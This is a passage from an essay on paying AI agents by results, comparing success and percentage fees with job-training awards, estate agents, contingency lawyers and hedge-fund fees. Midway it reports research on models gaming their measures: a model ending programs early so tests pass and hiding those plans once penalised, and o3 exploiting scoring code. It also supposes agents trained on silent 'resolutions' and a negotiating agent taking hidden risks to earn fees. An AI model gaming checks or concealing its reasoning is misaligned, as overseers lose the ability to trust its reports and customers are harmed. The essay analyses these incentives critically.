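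Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. A correct answer saves the shop $5 in staff time, while a wrong one costs it $5 in goodwill. Letting the agent try costs the shop $2 on average before any fee, so the agent should hand the question over to staff. But if half of the customers who get a wrong answer leave silently, and silence counts as success, the provider can expect to earn 64 cents from trying, at Fin's price, and nothing from handing over. Charging only for correct answers would roughly halve that to 30 cents, but the provider would still gain by trying, because a wrong answer costs it no more than a handover does.

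Fin's maker acknowledges part of the problem in *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, which warns that a conversation can count as resolved even if the customer has a poor experience.

### Job training in the United States

Economists have closely studied this kind of distortion in the programme that Congress created with the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. Local agencies trained poor and unemployed people, and the programme set aside 6% of its funds for performance awards and technical help. The awards depended partly on how many trainees had a job on the day the agency formally closed their enrolment. The agency could choose that day, up to 90 days after training ended.

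Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), found that agencies used this freedom to raise their awards. They tended to close a trainee's file promptly if the trainee had a job and to wait if not. If a trainee had a 40% chance of being employed on each of four possible dates, independently, an agency that picked the best date would report success 87% of the time. The true advantage was smaller, because real jobs last longer than a day and the dates are therefore not independent. Courty and Marschke also concluded that the manipulation made the training less effective.

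The sellers of support agents count a task as successful after a fixed period of customer silence, so they can't pick a convenient date for each customer. But each seller chose its own period and benefits from a short one. Two hours may be too short for a customer who plans to try the suggested repair that evening, and even 72 hours is too short to learn that a promised parcel never came.

The awards also gave agencies a reason to enrol applicants who would have found work anyway, because they rewarded employment itself, not the improvement that training was meant to produce. The evidence that agencies did so is mixed. James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber (1996) found that caseworkers at a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured applicants with poor job prospects despite the awards, because their wish to help the worst off outweighed the incentive. A rule for which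 conversations a software agent keeps includes no such preference unless the provider adds one.

### Easy cases and avoided charges

A uniform success fee makes easy tasks more attractive to the provider than hard ones. Suppose a hard question needs 60 cents of computation for a 50% chance of a resolution. With a fee of $0.99, the provider expects to lose about 10 cents by trying, so it hands the question over at once. If a resolution would save the shop $10, the two sides together forgo an expected gain of $4.40.

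A high resolution rate may save the shop little work if staff still have to handle the hard cases. Fin's *AI CS Part 1* says that questions requiring personal data or action in another system often make up a smaller share of the volume but a larger share of the staff's time. Fin's guide to comparing agents similarly distinguishes resolving 85% of password resets from resolving 65% of all queries.

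Charging more for difficult tasks would reduce this bias. Sierra distinguishes simple questions from problems that would normally take a 20-minute call with technical support. Zendesk says its tiers keep customers from overpaying for straightforward tasks, but it defines them by how far the agent got and whether the check confirmed it, not by how difficult the task is.

Charging different prices for different verdicts can also distort the agent's judgment. Fin also talks to prospective buyers and decides whether they meet a business's criteria for a sales lead. Sher lists a price of $9.99 for a prospect who qualifies and $0.99 for one who does not, so the provider earns about ten times as much for qualifying someone. The business limits this risk by writing the criteria, but a vague criterion such as "serious interest" still lets the agent qualify doubtful prospects. HubSpot removes this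 incentive from its customer agent by counting each lead as a resolution, whether it is qualified, partly qualified or unqualified. For its separate agent that finds new customers, HubSpot charges $1 per recommended lead and nothing for the rest.

Users have the opposite temptation, which is to get the result without triggering the charge. A shop that uses Fin pays $0.99 when the agent follows a written procedure that ends in a handover to staff, but nothing when the handover comes from an escalation rule for the whole workspace. The shop could avoid the fee for nearly the same work by moving the handover instruction from the procedure to the escalation rule. HubSpot charges nothing for replies that the agent drafts and an employee sends, so a shop with spare staff can use the agent's answers without paying per resolution.

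Some of the sellers' rules prevent such evasion. If an employee steps in after Fin has answered and the customer has not asked for more, the shop still pays. At HubSpot, assigning a conversation to an employee does not by itself cancel the charge. Under these rules, honest shops also pay when their staff step in because the answer was bad.

Refusing to pay can be even easier when the user alone judges the work. A programmer, for example, could reject a working repair and copy it anyway. If the user of the $20 agent disputes one real success in ten and the fee stays at $5, the provider earns $2.20 per cheap run and $2.05 per careful one. Even a little cheating by the user therefore leads to worse work.

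Another danger, which Martin mentions in *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift*, is that people could keep talking to an agent and then claim dissatisfaction, leaving Salesforce to pay for the computation. But the people who chat with the agent have little to gain from this because the shop pays the fee, which gives the shop more reason to encourage complaints.

### How the measure reaches the agent

A provider can optimize an agent for the measure used for billing by training it on that measure, choosing the model that scores best, or adjusting prompts and settings until the score improves.

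Fin's maker does at least the first two. If the resolution outcomes it used to train Apex include customers who left without an answer that worked, the training rewards some wrong answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* advises against a milder version of this, in which the model can earn the reward by reaching the right answer through a lucky guess or incorrect reasoning.

The company has chosen models using live tests that compare resolution rates and customer satisfaction, according to OpenAI, whose models it was testing. Zendesk selects a model and tunes the prompts for each use. OpenAI reports that Zendesk can put a new model into service in under 24 hours, and that it monitors resolution rate, speed and how often people edit the agent's output. Both companies track more than the measure that determines their revenue.

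Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large client's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when the new model arrived. At $0.99 per resolution, this brings in $6.93 more per hundred conversations, whether the additional customers had their problems solved or left without saying so. For Apex 2.0, Fin instead advertises 8.6% more "confirmed resolutions" than its predecessor, and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements). If "confirmed" means what it does in the billing rules, where the customer has to say that the answer helped, customers leaving silently cannot explain the 8.6% gain.

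No one knows whether fees have made any commercial agent worse in this way. Besides the experiment with incentive prompts, Su simulated 3,000-task workloads and found that a system of checks and rewards reduced the rate of gaming from 33% to 12%. But the simulated agents responded to incentives because Su had programmed them to.

There is better evidence that models learn to satisfy a measure instead of the goal behind it, although it comes from programming and research tasks with no money involved. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model in training that learned to end a program early so that unfinished code appeared to pass its tests. When the researchers penalised the model for revealing such plans in its reasoning, it learned to hide them and kept cheating.

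METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set. METR suggested that the model cheated more on the first set because it could see the scoring code. o3 is an old model by now, and passing a programming test is a very different sign of success from a customer leaving without saying anything.

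A direct test would be to train the same agent under two billing rules, one that counts silence as success and one that requires confirmation, and have independent reviewers judge the answers. Nobody appears to have published one. Sellers have the data to run such a test, but a bad result would cast doubt on their bills.

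## A percentage of the money gained or saved

A percentage fee grows with the amount the agent gains, saves or moves for the user, unlike a success fee. Suppose an agent claims refunds from airlines. If the provider charges $10 per refund, it earns the same from a $50 refund as from a $400 one, so it has no reason to reject the airline's first offer. If it charges 10%, it earns $5 from the smaller refund and $40 from the larger.

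When a task can only succeed or fail, a percentage fee is equivalent to a success fee. In the $20 example, a 25% share equals the $5 minimum success fee, while a 5% share pays only $1 per success and leads the agent to choose cheap runs.

With the same costs and success rates, a 5% share would be enough for a $100 task, because it would pay $5. A provider that charges 5% on everything will therefore be careful with $100 tasks and careless with $20 ones. On a $200 task it will collect $10 per success, twice what careful work requires.

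### Estate agents

A percentage fee also affects when an agent stops working. *Contingency Fee Conflicts* (Calandrillo et al., 2023) puts an estate agent's own share of the commission at about 1.5% of the price, or $4,500 on a $300,000 house. If a few more weeks of viewings raised the price to $310,000, the agent would earn only $150 more, while most of the extra $10,000 would go to the owner.

Agents who sell their own houses keep the whole of any increase in the sale price. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared these sales with agents' sales for clients, adjusting for observable differences, to test whether agents sell clients' houses too cheaply and too quickly. The agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, of which an agent working for a client would receive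 about $167.

Later work disputes the price difference, because agents may own better houses in ways that a database of rooms and floor areas does not record. *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) added information from the text of the listings, and the premium on agents' own houses faded. An earlier version, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (2018), puts the premium before that adjustment at 3% to 4% in both Phoenix and Atlanta. But if agents write better descriptions of their own houses, the text partly measures their effort, and adjusting for the text hides some of the effect Levitt and Syverson were looking for.

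The agent's motive to stop early follows from the arithmetic and does not depend on either study. How much money clients lose because of it remains uncertain.

### Lawyers who take a share

Lawyers for injured people in the United States usually work for a contingency fee, which is commonly 33% to 40% of what the client recovers and nothing if the client recovers nothing. That share is more than twenty times the estate agent's 1.5%, but the lawyer still does all of any further work and receives only part of the benefit.

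Calandrillo and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 claim with a 60% chance of winning at trial. The lawyer takes a third of any recovery and pays the $15,000 that a trial costs. The client can expect $40,000 from a trial, so a settlement has to reach $60,000 to be as good. The lawyer can expect only $5,000 after costs, and therefore prefers any settlement above $15,000. Together they can expect $45,000 from a trial, so the lawyer would settle for too little and the client would hold out for too much. The client has the final say but depends on the lawyer's advice.

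In another example from Calandrillo and colleagues, ten hours of work produce a settlement of $15,000, and thirty more hours would raise it to $21,000. The lawyer's third of the extra $6,000 is $67 an hour, so few lawyers would continue. They treat this as a betrayal of the client, but they also suppose that the lawyer aims to earn at least $350 an hour. If other cases pay that much, the thirty hours are worth $10,500 elsewhere, and stopping is better for lawyer and client combined. The extra work brings in $200 an hour in total, so stopping is wasteful only if the lawyer's time is worth between $67 and $200 an hour.

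Evidence on whether contingency lawyers work less is mixed. Calandrillo and colleagues cite Herbert Kritzer's comparison of 371 lawyers paid by the hour with 267 paid by contingency. The contingency lawyers worked significantly fewer hours on claims below $6,000, but there was no significant difference on claims above $10,000. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, by Helland and colleagues, reports that 84% of cases there settled and that the average recovery was almost the same in settled and litigated cases. This gives no sign that clients lose much by settling, although the cases that go to court may differ from those that settle.

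In the best comparison with hourly fees, percentage fees did better. Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, compared US states and also studied medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after a law limited contingency fees. They found that hourly fees led to more low-quality lawsuits and slower settlements. According to Calandrillo and colleagues, claims took 21% longer to settle where the law limited the percentage. The delay could mean that lawyers paid by the hour prolong cases to bill more, as Helland and Tabarrok argue, or that contingency lawyers normally settle too soon, as Calandrillo and colleagues argue.

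Helland and Klick (2006), in *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, found a pattern that fits deliberate delay better. They studied 408 class actions, in which one lawyer represents many victims, in four federal court districts. Cases tended to settle early where courts usually based fees on a percentage, but where courts usually based fees on hours, settlement became more likely as the trial approached. A lawyer paid by the hour gains from every month of negotiation but risks the whole fee at trial, so it is most profitable to settle just before the trial begins.

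Percentage fees also influence which cases lawyers accept. *Why Plaintiffs Attorneys Use Contingent and Defense Attorneys Fixed Fee Contracts* (Emons and Fluet) argues that lawyers who know more than their clients about a case's value will pursue strong cases and drop weak ones if they receive a share of the money recovered. *Medical Malpractice Reform* (Dwyer 2006) quotes the Congressional Budget Office's opposite claim that lawyers take many cases with little chance of success and use the fees from cases they win to cover the cases they lose. Helland and Tabarrok's results support Emons and Fluet.

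But this selection also excludes some claims that are worth pursuing. If a case costs $15,000 to pursue, a lawyer with a one-third share will accept it only if the expected recovery is at least $45,000. Pursuing a claim with an expected recovery of $30,000 would leave the lawyer and client $15,000 better off in total, but no lawyer would take it for a one-third share. Limiting the share to a quarter would raise the threshold to $60,000. *Competition and Contingency Fees* (Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, 2026) reports that such limits have led lawyers to reject good claims. A provider of AI agents that charges a percentage has the same reason to turn down small jobs.

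### The baseline

Charging a share of savings requires a baseline, which is an estimate of what the user would have paid without the agent. Some contingency contracts include one. If a client already has an offer, the lawyer may take a percentage only of what the client recovers above it.

Suppose a company pays a supplier $1,000,000 a year for packaging. An agent negotiates the price down to $900,000 for the same quantity and quality, and the agent's provider charges 20% of the first year's saving. But the market price of packaging has fallen by 6%, so the company would probably have paid $940,000 without the agent. The supplier, expecting to bargain, had first asked for $1,040,000.

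| Baseline | Amount | Recorded saving | Provider's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's price | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Last year's price, adjusted for the market | $940,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Supplier's opening demand | $1,040,000 | $140,000 | $28,000 |

Last year's price is easy to verify, but using it as the baseline gives the agent credit for the fall in the market. If the market instead rose by 8% and the agent held the increase to 2%, the company would save $60,000 but the provider would earn nothing. A published price index corrects for market changes if it covers the right goods. The opening demand is the least reliable baseline because the supplier can inflate it without losing anything, and an agent that knows its provider's fee depends on that demand has a reason to invite a high one.

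If the parties fix the baseline in advance, a mistake in it mainly moves money from one side to the other. It usually doesn't affect how hard the provider works, because each further $1,000 off the price earns the provider another $200 under all three baselines in the table. The mistake does more damage if the baseline is so low that the agent has little hope of beating it, since the provider then has little reason to try. A provider that can choose among a company's contracts will also pick those whose baselines are too generous, much as lawyers pick strong cases.

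A company with hundreds of similar supply contracts could estimate the baseline by giving the agent a random half of them, leaving the other half to its staff, and comparing the results. During the experiment, the company gives up any savings the agent would have made on the staff's half.

The contract also has to define a saving. The company should calculate it per unit and multiply by the number of units it buys, or a drop in orders will look like successful bargaining. A seller can also lower its price in exchange for longer delivery times or a weaker warranty, and the provider profits from accepting those terms if the contract doesn't account for them.

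A baseline lets the principal afford to offer the agent a much larger share. An estate agent who received 30% of everything above $285,000 would earn $4,500 on a $300,000 sale, the same as with 1.5% of the full price. Raising the price by another $10,000 would then earn the agent an extra $3,000 instead of $150. But the agent also takes on more risk, and earns nothing if the house turns out to be worth only $280,000.

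### Dividing the credit

Even with a perfect baseline, several parties may have contributed to the saving. Suppose the company's purchasing manager got a quote from a rival supplier, and the agent used it in the negotiation. The agent alone would have saved $20,000 and the quote alone $10,000, but together they saved $40,000.

The company would have saved $30,000 less without the agent and $20,000 less without the quote. If each party gets credit for what the company would have lost without it, the credits add up to $50,000, more than the $40,000 the company saved. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each party adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. The agent's credit is then $25,000 and the manager's is $15,000. A 20% fee on the agent's credit would earn the provider $5,000, instead of $8,000 on the full savings.

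The company sees only the $40,000, so it would have to estimate what the agent and the quote would each have achieved alone, and the provider would dispute the estimate. It is simpler to agree in advance on a share of the total saving, whoever causes it. The provider still earns 20 cents for every dollar off the price. But it also earns money from the manager's work, and the company has to keep track of the shares it promises, because if it promises 20% of the same saving to five providers, it will keep none of it.

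### OpenAI and the value of discoveries

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company might take a share of what its customers earn from discoveries. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) expects licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing to "share in the value created" in fields such as drug discovery and energy. According to *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*, she gave the example in a podcast of a successful drug from which OpenAI would receive "a licensed portion of all its sales", and called this "great alignment".

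OpenAI charges for its API by usage, so a failed run can cost as much as a successful one. This contradicts Friar's other claim, that customers' spending on the API grows in proportion to the outcomes it delivers.

Reports such as Efrati's *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries* raised worries that the company would claim part of what ordinary users invent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that Friar had meant partnerships that large organisations had shown interest in. He said that OpenAI was not doing this yet, and that any future deal would be a separate agreement with a company and would not affect individual users.

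On 3 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the idea as a form of investment. OpenAI could pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" in return, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* reports that he was thinking of work too expensive for customers to finance alone.

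Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, argues that a drug company has little reason to give up a share of its sales for help with discovery, because the trials are the expensive part. Finding candidate drugs is not what holds medicine back, he writes, and candidates designed with AI do better in the first phase of trials but are no more likely to win approval. In April 2026, no drug designed entirely by AI had passed the third phase, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

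This objection is about attribution. A share of all sales credits the model with contributing to everything after the discovery, including years of trials that somebody else paid for. It also assumes that the company would have found no drug without the model. A low percentage could allow for both problems, but it would weaken the "alignment" that Friar mentions. Sales depend on so much besides the quality of the model's work that they are a poor measure of how careful OpenAI was.

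Altman's argument is stronger because it does not rely on incentives. A small company that cannot afford the computation may prefer to pay only if it succeeds. Suppose a project needs $1 million of computation and has a 1% chance of leading to a drug with $5 billion in sales. A 2% royalty would cover the cost on average, ignoring the long wait for payment. But a company that privately estimates its chance of success at 5% would expect to pay $5 million in royalties, so it would buy the computation outright if it could, leaving OpenAI with weaker projects and companies that cannot afford to pay upfront.

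It is unclear whether OpenAI has since agreed to such a deal. When it announced a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk in April, neither company would say whether the deal included a share of sales, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*. The option to pay only for completed tasks, which The Information reported in August, is a success fee.

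### When agents are cheap and plentiful

Shahidi and colleagues doubt that AI agents can command the prices that human agents do. They say human agents earn large sums in disputes and negotiations, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the best people are scarce and the prospect of a large payment makes them work extraordinarily hard. Neither reason easily applies to software, which firms can copy at almost no cost and which does not work harder for money.

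They see one reason prices could still rise with the stakes. If an agent performs better with more computation, users will want to spend more on important transactions. But they expect the benefit of extra computation to diminish. Providers might then offer free agents supported by advertising, bundle them with phones or deliveries, or charge a subscription plus a fee per request.

The argument is persuasive about the level of prices but less so about their form. The provider still decides how much computation to buy, and a percentage fee gives it an immediate reason to buy more for a large transaction, which a flat fee does not. When computation is cheap, a very small percentage may be enough. Suppose an agent could save up to $50,000 on a contract, and each $10 of computation captures half of the remaining savings. The provider keeps buying computation as long as its share of the savings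 from the next $10 is more than $10.

| Provider's share | Computation | Saving | Fee | User keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $90 | $49,902 | $9,980 | $39,922 |
| 5% | $70 | $49,609 | $2,480 | $47,129 |
| 1% | $50 | $48,438 | $484 | $47,953 |
| 0.1% | $20 | $37,500 | $38 | $37,463 |

Of these four shares, the user does best with 1%. The provider still makes more than $400 on $50 of computation. A rival that charged 0.1% would leave the user about $10,500 worse off. If savings kept growing substantially with further computation instead of levelling off, a small share would cost the user more.

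However, competition may not bring percentages down this far. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar point out that estate agents are numerous and can easily enter the profession, yet their commission rates hardly respond to market conditions. Injury lawyers compete hard for clients, but not on price. Lawyers of different quality charge nearly the same percentage, and when they have found ways to cut their costs, they seem to have kept the savings.

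Engstrom and Holland-Stergar attribute this mainly to a lack of information. Only 4.4% of the 500 injury lawyers' websites they examined mentioned the usual fee. Clients also give little thought to a percentage that they may never owe, that falls due far in the future, and that the lawyer deducts before they receive the money. A share of savings from an AI agent could be just as easy to overlook. However, if providers publish their percentages and results, users could have another agent compare them.

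## How incentive fees in investment funds work

Investment funds offer the best evidence on what happens when clients pay an agent by results. The results are measured in money, so nobody has to judge whether a customer who didn't respond was satisfied. Funds record their returns regularly, and investors can compare those returns with a market index or with other funds. The contracts also vary. Some managers earn only a percentage of the assets, others also take a share of the profits, and a few lose pay when they do badly.

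Fund investors, like users of AI agents, see the result but not what produced it. A good year may reflect skill, luck, or a risk that has not yet gone wrong. The fund manager also chooses how much risk to take with the client's money, so the fee can affect that choice as well as the manager's effort.

### The parts of the fee

Hedge funds, which are largely unregulated investment pools, usually charge a *management fee*, a fixed annual percentage of the money in the fund, in addition to the incentive fee on profits. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a 1% to 2% management fee and a 20% incentive fee as common. A *hurdle rate* is the return a fund must exceed before the manager earns an incentive fee.

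A *high-water mark* is the highest value the investment has reached so far, and the manager earns an incentive fee only on gains above it. Suppose an investor puts $1,000 into a fund with a 20% incentive fee. For simplicity, the fund charges no management fee, and the investor pays the incentive fee separately, so it does not reduce the fund's value.

| Year | Gain or loss | Value at year's end | Fee with a high-water mark | Fee without one |
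|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$100 | $1,100 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | −$50 | $1,050 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | +$60 | $1,110 | $2 | $12 |

In the third year, the first $50 of the gain only makes up for the loss, so the manager earns 20% of the remaining $10. The fees total $22, or 20% of the total gain of $110. Without the high-water mark, they would total $32, or 29% of the gain. A hurdle rate of 5% would halve the first year's fee, because the first $50 of that year's gain would belong to the investor.

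The high-water mark cancels future fees but does not refund past ones, so an investor who leaves after the second year has paid $20 on a gain of $50. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross (1998), in *High Water Marks*, calculate that the mark makes the performance fee worth less to the manager, but that the fee is still a claim on a significant part of the investor's wealth.

### Why the fee is an option

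An incentive fee works like a call option on a fifth of the fund. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, so its holder profits if the market price rises above the fixed price and otherwise lets the option lapse. Similarly, the manager receives 20% of any rise above the mark and loses nothing if the fund falls. Options are worth more when prices swing more, because the holder gains more from larger rises and is protected from larger falls.

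Suppose a manager with no skill runs a $100 million fund and makes a bet that is equally likely to raise or lower its value by 10%. The fee is $2 million after a gain and nothing after a loss, or $1 million on average. If the possible gain or loss is 30% instead, the average fee is $3 million. The investors gain nothing on average before fees, so the whole fee comes out of their capital.

Hurdle rates and high-water marks reduce these fees, but they also make large bets relatively more attractive.

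| Situation | Average fee from a 10% bet | Average fee from a 30% bet |
|---|---|---|
| Fund at its high-water mark | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Same fund with a 5% hurdle | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Fund worth $90 million, mark at $100 million | $0 | $1.7 million |

In the last case, winning the smaller bet would bring the fund to only $99 million, so a manager who wants a fee this year has to make a larger bet.

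An adviser with several clients can collect such fees without taking any risk. *Performance Based Advisory Compensation* (1992), a report chapter by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cites a concern from early studies that advisers might tell some clients to buy a security and others to sell it. If two clients take opposite positions of $50 million each and the price moves by 10%, one of them gains $5 million and the adviser earns $1 million, whichever way the price moves.

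### The fulcrum fee

A fulcrum fee rises when the fund beats an index and falls by the same amount when the fund trails the index by an equal margin. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of "specified period"* (2011) uses the term more strictly, for the midpoint, which is the fee the manager earns when the fund and the index perform equally well.

Suppose the midpoint fee on a $100 million fund is $2 million, and the manager gains or loses 20% of the difference between the fund's return and the index's. A fair bet that puts the fund 10% above or below the index then makes the fee either $4 million or nothing. The average fee is still $2 million, so the manager no longer gains by gambling.

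With a 30% bet, the fee would be $8 million after a win and minus $4 million after a loss, or $2 million on average. If the fee cannot fall below zero, the average rises to $4 million and gambling pays again. The contract therefore has to limit increases as strictly as decreases. If the fee can vary only between zero and $4 million, the average returns to $2 million.

But this limit removes the manager's gain only from bets with even odds. Consider a bet that raises the fund's value by 10% ten times out of eleven and loses everything the other time. This bet is also fair, but the manager earns $4 million ten times out of eleven, an average of $3.6 million. Losing the whole fund costs the manager no more than falling 10% behind the index.

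The choice of benchmark also matters, because it determines which risks the manager can take without affecting the fee. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021), in *Carrot and Stick*, model investors who hire a manager with private information and a different attitude to risk. They find that a symmetric fee tied to a suitable benchmark moves the portfolio towards the risk investors want and captures nearly all the value of the manager's information.

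*Heads we win, tails you lose*, by Clare, Motson and colleagues (2014), asks in its subtitle why more fund managers do not offer symmetric fees. One reason may be that they would earn less. In the coin-flip example, a manager who replaced a one-sided incentive fee with a symmetric one would give up $1 million to $3 million a year unless the management fee rose to compensate.

### Whether option-like pay makes managers reckless

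The coin-flip example assumes a manager who cares only about the average fee, gets paid once and has nothing to lose afterwards. Economists have changed these assumptions in different ways and reached different conclusions about risk.

Starks (1987), in *Performance Incentive Fees*, compared a symmetric contract with a bonus contract and found that the symmetric contract better aligned the manager's interests with the investor's, though it did not necessarily remove the conflict between them. The result holds in a restricted mean-variance setting, where people judge a portfolio only by its average return and how much that return varies.

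Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, showed that the same option can make a manager either bolder or more cautious. In her model, a risk-averse manager receives the option's payoff on a single date and can adjust the portfolio at any time until then. Because the option pays the same for every final value below the benchmark, the manager gives up the chance of ending just short of it for a better chance of ending well above it. As the fund's value approaches zero, the volatility of its investments increases without limit.

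When a fund is well above the benchmark, the manager's fee rises and falls with the fund, so the manager may take less risk than with their own money. A larger share of the profits makes the manager more cautious. For example, a manager who will tolerate a $2 million swing in pay can let a $100 million fund swing by 20% if the fee is 10% of profits, but only by 10% if the fee is 20%.

Carpenter's result holds only if the manager cannot sell the option's risk privately. *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of lecture slides on these models, explains that a manager who could would make the fund as volatile as possible to maximise the option's value. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* similarly concludes that contracts need trading restrictions because managers can otherwise undo the incentives in their fees.

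Stephen Ross showed in 2004 that no pay schedule makes every manager more willing to gamble. The fee's option-like shape encourages risk, but a larger share of the profits makes the manager's pay swing more, which discourages it. The schedule also changes how rich the manager expects to be, which can increase or reduce their dislike of risk. The overall effect depends on the individual manager's attitude to risk.

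Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, found that even a manager who is indifferent to risk will limit it if the fund has a high-water mark and no fixed end date. Such a manager puts a constant fraction of the fund into risky assets. The result depends on the indefinite horizon, because a manager who loses money today earns no incentive fees until the fund recovers to its mark.

Suppose a skilled manager of a $100 million fund can earn 5% every year without risk, and considers adding one bet in the first year that would gain or lose $30 million. Without the bet, the first year's fee is $1 million. With it, the fund ends the year at either $135 million or $75 million, and the average fee is $3.5 million.

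But over seven years, the high-water mark cancels this advantage. If the bet fails, the fund needs about six years to return to $100 million, and the manager earns almost nothing in that time. Total fees average $8.1 million with or without the bet. Without a high-water mark, the manager would average $10.6 million by betting, because the fund would pay fees throughout its recovery.

An impatient manager might still take the bet, since it brings some fees forward. A manager who can close the fund after a loss and open another also avoids the years without fees, because the new fund starts with a new high-water mark.

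Drechsler (2014), in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, studied what happens when a manager loses the job if the fund falls too far below its high-water mark. A manager with poor prospects elsewhere wants to keep earning management fees, so they reduce risk as losses mount and take none at the dismissal threshold. But a manager with good prospects elsewhere and a distant threshold takes more risk after losses.

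Lan, Wang and Yang (2013), in *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, likewise found that after losses, a manager who does not mind risk borrows less to invest, to help the fund survive. In their calibration, management fees make up most of the manager's pay, so the manager has a steady income to protect.

The management fee restrains a manager's risk-taking only if losses put the fee in danger. *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* concludes that, without the threat of dismissal, the fee encourages risk below the high-water mark because it insures the manager against a year without incentive fees. When a large loss can close the fund, however, a manager who falls further below the mark either takes steadily less risk or takes more at first and then less.

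### Imitating skill

These models mostly describe what a manager does with known investment opportunities. Investors also have to work out whether the manager has any skill. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

The method is to sell insurance against a rare event. In their earlier working paper, Foster and Young describe a manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to return 10 percentage points more than one-year government bonds, which pay 4%.

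1. Oz sells 111 options, each of which pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market.
2. Buyers pay the fair price of $100,000 per option, which brings in $11.1 million.
3. Oz puts all $111.1 million into government bonds, which is enough to pay the buyers if the event happens.
4. If it does not happen, the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million. If it does, only about $4.5 million is left.

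In a good year, Oz collects $2 million in management fees and about $2.3 million in incentive fees, although anyone could have bought the bonds. The chance of five good years in a row is 59%, and Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million over those five years. According to the paper, he can open a new fund under another name after a crash.

An unskilled manager can use the same method to imitate any record. Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 10% a year. The unskilled manager can try to match that with a fair bet that turns $100 into $110 with a probability of 100/110, or about 91%, and into nothing otherwise. In general, the chance of matching an annual excess return of α for *T* years without a crash is 1/(1 + α)^*T*.

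| Annual excess return | 5 years without a crash | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

An unskilled manager who imitates a 3% excess return for ten years can therefore expect at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees. The skilled manager produces 34% more money for investors, so the imitator's fees are just as high relative to the money each produces. Daily reports do not prevent this, because the imitator can make smaller bets each day and have the same chance of surviving the year.

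Foster and Young examined three changes to the contract. The first is to pay the manager only at the end. If the fee is 20% of the final excess return and the benchmark doubles over ten years, a manager with $100 million who imitates the 3% record still has a 74% chance of earning $13.8 million.

The second is to make managers invest their own money in the fund. This deters some managers who dislike risk from gambling, but a fair bet does not reduce the average value of a manager's stake. Managers may also be able to offset the stake with private trades.

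The third is to charge the manager for losses. Suppose a manager who achieves the 3% record for ten years earns $10 million, but has to deposit a sum that investors keep if the fund crashes. All figures are relative to the benchmark. An imitator has a 74% chance of winning the $10 million and a 26% chance of losing the deposit, so the contract stops being worthwhile once the deposit exceeds about $29 million. But a skilled manager gives up the 34% they could have earned by investing the deposit privately over the ten years. On $29 million, that is about $10 million, so the contract stops being worthwhile for the skilled manager at about the same deposit.

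This result assumes that the imitator is indifferent to risk and that the skilled manager can earn the same return on private money. A smaller penalty is enough to deter an imitator who dislikes risk. Foster and Young argue that without any penalty, managers will usually fake some excess return no matter how much they dislike risk, because they can choose a modest target that they are unlikely to miss.

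The better remedy is to look at how the manager earns the money. An investor who saw Oz's options and bonds would recognise the strategy at once. Foster and Young (2010) conclude that even postponed bonuses and clawbacks of past bonuses cannot stop the gaming unless managers disclose their positions and strategies. Foster and Young (2007) also suggest in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, a newspaper-style version of the argument, that managers could tell investors how much the fund might lose or guarantee a limit on losses.

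Nobody knows how many managers do this deliberately. Foster and Young doubt that most hedge funds behave like Oz, but say that positions with frequent gains and rare large losses are common. They cite evidence that many equity funds have returns resembling those from selling insurance against a market fall. A manager who sincerely believes that the market overestimates a danger would hold the same positions.

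An AI agent that negotiates contracts could produce the same pattern. Suppose it saves a company $100,000 on packaging by accepting a clause with a 5% chance of costing the company $2 million. The expected saving is zero, but a provider that takes 20% of savings collects $20,000, and 95% of such deals look like successes. The company is better placed than Oz's investors, however, because it can read the contract before signing.

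### The US rule

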